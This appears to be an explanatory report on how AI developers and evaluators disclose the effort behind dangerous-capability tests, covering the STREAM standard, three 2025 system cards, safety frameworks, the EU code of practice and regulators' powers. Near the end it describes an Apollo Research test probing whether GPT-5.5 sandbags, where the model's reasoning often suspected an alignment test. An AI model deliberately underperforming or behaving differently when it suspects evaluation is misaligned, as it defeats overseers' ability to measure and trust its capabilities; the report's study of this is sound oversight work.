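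| Subject | Minimum | Added for the full point |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Which versions the evaluator tested, whether one was identical to the released model, and whether it had the full safeguards | If the evaluator tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released model's |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on, and whether the evaluator tried to get past them | How hard it tried, for example in hours, or why it did not try |
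| Methods | How the evaluator prompted the model and sampled its answers, and which tools, scaffold and fine-tuning it used | How it designed the prompts, the fine-tuning data, the limits on tokens or time, and how randomly the model chose its tokens |

Other criteria cover the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty and the effect of changing the test conditions. The last matters because it can show readers whether the score was still rising when the team stopped. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with the better scaffold, longer limits and the best of five answers. An evaluator who made no such comparisons can still get the full point by explaining why.

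STREAM scores how fully a model card reports its tests, so a high score is not evidence of effort. A team that wrote one prompt in an afternoon and ran it once, with no tools and a limit of 4,000 tokens, could earn the full point for methods if its card described all this in detail. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a card can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are highly flawed. The standard is still useful because readers of such a card could see how little effort the team had made.

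The criteria omit some important facts. A card must state the token limit, but not how many tokens the model used or why each run stopped, so a reader could not detect a false plateau. Staff time is also optional, except as one way to describe attempts to get past safeguards. Yet McCaslin and colleagues' example answer for the methods criterion includes six researchers working for eight weeks, 120 hours from outside specialists and 40 hours of advice from experts in the field. A reader could probably judge the evaluator's diligence better from those figures than from the token limit.

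### Three system cards from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's developers applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the three developers graded the card separately, and then the group settled disagreements. They let the companies' safety teams comment on the grades.

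The best-described test in the o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The best-described test in the Claude card met 11 of 23, and the one in the Gemini card met 5 of 19. Together, the cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. No card even partly met the other seven, which include the methods criterion.

The cards may still have included some details about elicitation. A card must supply every item in the minimum to earn half a point, so one that described its prompts and tools but not how it sampled answers would score zero. Still, a reader could not reconstruct the complete set-up of even one chemistry or biology test from any of the three cards.

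A missing detail can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of laboratory problems, in a version where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended version, where the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after OpenAI's card, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI did not warn readers that the easier version might be too easy to separate the two models.

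The Gemini card compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When the graders added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers may have left out elicitation details to avoid helping attackers, because the details were commercially valuable, or by oversight. The comparison covers three cards from a few months of one year, and its three graders had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed.

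The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 review covered a wider range of tests and compared developers' publications with the European code of practice. Its entries for the three developers that mentioned any elicitation methods show how much the detail varied:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 on a long virology test | 12 on hacking puzzles and simulated networks | 10 to 50 on hacking tests, 50 on deception tests |
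| Token or time limits | Flexible token limits in hacking tests | Not listed | 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of 2 hours in machine-learning tests |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in one hacking test | Used "where relevant", tests not specified | Used in hacking, machine-learning and deception tests |
| Tools | Hacking and weapons-related tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Prompt work | Prompts revised after reading failures, in weapons-related tests | Used "where relevant", tests not specified | Weapons-related and hacking tests |

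The attempt counts are the most useful entries because readers can use them in calculations. By the zero-success formula, 12 failures and no successes would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22% per attempt, compared with 45% for five failures and 5.8% for 50. Gemini's two machine-learning settings each total about 32 hours of running time, so publishing both scores would show whether longer runs help more than additional runs.

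Most of the other entries only record that a developer mentioned a method, so the indicator is much more useful for identifying what developers leave out than for ranking their effort.

### What safety frameworks promise

A system card describes tests a developer has already run. A safety framework sets out how the developer intends to test and what it will do about the results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, SaferAI rated 12 frameworks using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

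The leading companies scored much higher on elicitation than on most other subjects. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining why its elicitation methods were comprehensive enough, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, but five companies scored zero. Scores were lower for addressing how later improvements, such as fine-tuning or better scaffolds, might raise a model's abilities. No company scored above 50% on that, and seven scored 10% or less. All 12 companies scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

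SaferAI rated companies' written commitments, not their practice, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than it has promised. OpenAI's framework got the highest mark for its elicitation strategies, but its GPT-5 card did not specify which strategies each test used.

California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which adds that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that promises 50 attempts per task takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate elicitation". The law may therefore encourage vague promises unless somebody also sets a minimum for elicitation effort.

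### The European code

The European Union comes closer to setting a minimum standard. Its binding AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could spread on a large scale, to evaluate those models, test them adversarially and report serious incidents, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act leaves open the details of elicitation, which are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake.

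The code defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model so that a test can accurately measure all the capabilities it can likely attain. Appendix 3.2 requires methods that are at least "state of the art" and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as best, and it places the state of the art beyond that. A signatory therefore can't justify its methods just by showing that its competitors use them too. Its tests must match both potential attackers and the scaffolds and tools that the model is likely to have in ordinary products.

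Appendix 3.4 deals with the resources behind a test:

- The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field are examples of suitable qualifications.
- It must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- It must have enough computing for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and reruns.
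- It must have enough staff and engineering support, including to find bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the score.

The last item is unusual among rules of this kind because it covers the reading of failed runs. Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate resources. But a signatory may rely on a firm's own assurance that it has enough staff, so the code is a weak check on firms that send too few people.

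Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a confidential "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report must describe how the signatory elicited the model and what access and resources the internal and outside teams had. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any runs important for understanding a risk. The office can request many more samples.

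A small random check of logs, such as five samples, can reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare event. If one run in 355 succeeded, the five samples would include it only 1.4% of the time, so its disclosure would depend on the signatory's honesty. The signatory also draws the samples itself. The office could remove that weakness by choosing the run numbers when it asks for more samples.

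Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. That is long enough for a later team to work out how much of a missed ability the original evaluator could have found with the methods of its time. However, the rule doesn't mention run logs, so a developer could presumably delete them and still comply, leaving nothing to check the description against.

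The code also exempts developers from using outside evaluators and publishing a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. To qualify, the model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the older one on suitable lightweight benchmarks. Poor elicitation could therefore help a model qualify by lowering its scores. The code's elicitation standard applies to these benchmarks too, but under the exemption developers can do without the outsiders most likely to notice a breach.

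### What OpenAI recommends

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for third-party testing lists what outside evaluators' reports should contain. The list emphasizes computing resources more than STREAM or the code does. Under it, reports should include the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the running time, the cost and, where that makes sense, the expected cost per success. They should also state which claim the test supports, and describe a score as a lower bound if it was still rising when the budget ran out.

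The list also includes the evaluator's checks for problems that could distort the score. OpenAI's example is a test by Apollo Research, which led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still got nearly every question right, which suggests that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. Readers who saw only the scores would have taken them as stronger evidence against sandbagging than they were.

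| | STREAM | OpenAI's list | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or time limits | Yes | Yes, with turns and cost | Only through the general duty to describe elicitation |
| Number of attempts | Yes | Yes | Only through the general duty |
| Scaffold and tools | Yes | Yes | Only through the general duty |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes | No | Only through the general duty |
| Staffing | No | No | Yes, among the resources that teams received |
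| Transcripts | One example question and answer | No | At least five random samples per test |
| Who sees it | The public | Readers of outside evaluators' reports | The AI Office, with a summary for the public |
| Legal force | None | None | Voluntary code that supports a binding law |

None of the three lists covers why runs stopped or which settings the evaluator tried and discarded. The International Network's guide covers discarded settings, but it is also only advice.

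OpenAI wrote its list for outsiders who test its models, and the company has no obligation to apply it to its own system cards. Doing so would be a reasonable test of the recommendations, because OpenAI's own teams have more time with each model than any outside evaluator.

### Who can demand the records

The European Commission describes the European code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show compliance in other ways. Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. A developer that hasn't signed must still evaluate a model with systemic risk, but it isn't bound by the code's requirements of 20 business days and five samples.

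Only the AI Office can demand the underlying records. The public is entitled at most to a summary that describes the results at a high level, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information from it. Outsiders judging a null result therefore have to trust that the office has read the evidence and would object if it were poor.

The office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists them as requesting technical documentation, running its own evaluations, demanding corrections and issuing fines. The power to run evaluations matters most for a null result, because the office could repeat the test with better elicitation. Models already on the market when the Act's duties began in August 2025 have a transition period.

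The Commission used its power to request information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security, so it is unclear how many companies received the safety questions.

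The Commission hasn't named the companies, and a request doesn't imply a violation. Mondaq's list of subjects includes outside evaluations but not elicitation, token counts or run logs. The office may have asked for these, but there is no public evidence that any regulator has yet demanded an evaluator's effort records and checked them. If the replies are insufficient, the office can then test a model itself.

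The office is also considering who should do such testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and its *Call for participants* sought experts' views on "embedded" evaluations.

### Would more detail help attackers?

Developers have a fair reason to withhold some details of their elicitation work. Attackers could use a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals, or a scaffold that doubles its success at hacking. Even disclosing that an evaluator found one approach promising could draw attackers' attention to it.

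Effort can often be described without these details. An example answer in STREAM describes a team that spent 240 person-hours over six weeks using 47 techniques for getting past refusals and 39 for getting past filters. Readers can tell from these numbers that the team went far beyond plain requests, and the numbers are of almost no use to an attacker. Token counts, numbers of attempts and the reasons runs stopped are also harmless in most cases. The main exception is the cost per success, from which a criminal could learn that an attack is affordable, but a test with no successes has no such figure.

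McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. A card that does this loses no points. But the statement is a short reassurance from a body whose work the public can't see. The body could write that the elicitation was rigorous whether it spent an hour on the file or repeated the key runs. The statement should therefore describe what the body checked and how long it spent, which wouldn't reveal anything dangerous.

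### Could small evaluators afford it?

Detailed reporting takes time, and evaluators with a few staff and a short testing window have little to spare. Large companies can hire people to do it. If detailed reporting became mandatory, small independent evaluators might leave the field, and developers would do more of the testing themselves.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep the reporting burden low. They supply a three-page template and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria when they wrote their own sample answers. If a developer hires an outside firm, each can fill in the parts it knows best. Most of the facts are already recorded, since the software that runs a test stores the limits, the number of runs and the scaffold's settings.

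Some evidence costs extra to produce. To show how the score changes under three set-ups, an evaluator has to run the test three times, which would raise the computing cost of UK AISI's 71 hacking tasks, with five runs each, from $3,550 to about $10,650. Most firms that test frontier models can afford the computing, but they may not be able to afford the staff time to build two more set-ups. The developer could pay for both, as the code already requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate resources.

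The code also lets small and medium-sized developers send the AI Office a less detailed Model Report and ask it for help finding and supporting outside evaluators. This is fair to small companies, but it makes their reports harder to interpret. Omitting an account of elicitation counts against a large developer, but a small one may only have used the exemption. A small firm with good records would therefore do well to publish them anyway, since readers otherwise can't distinguish it from a careless one.
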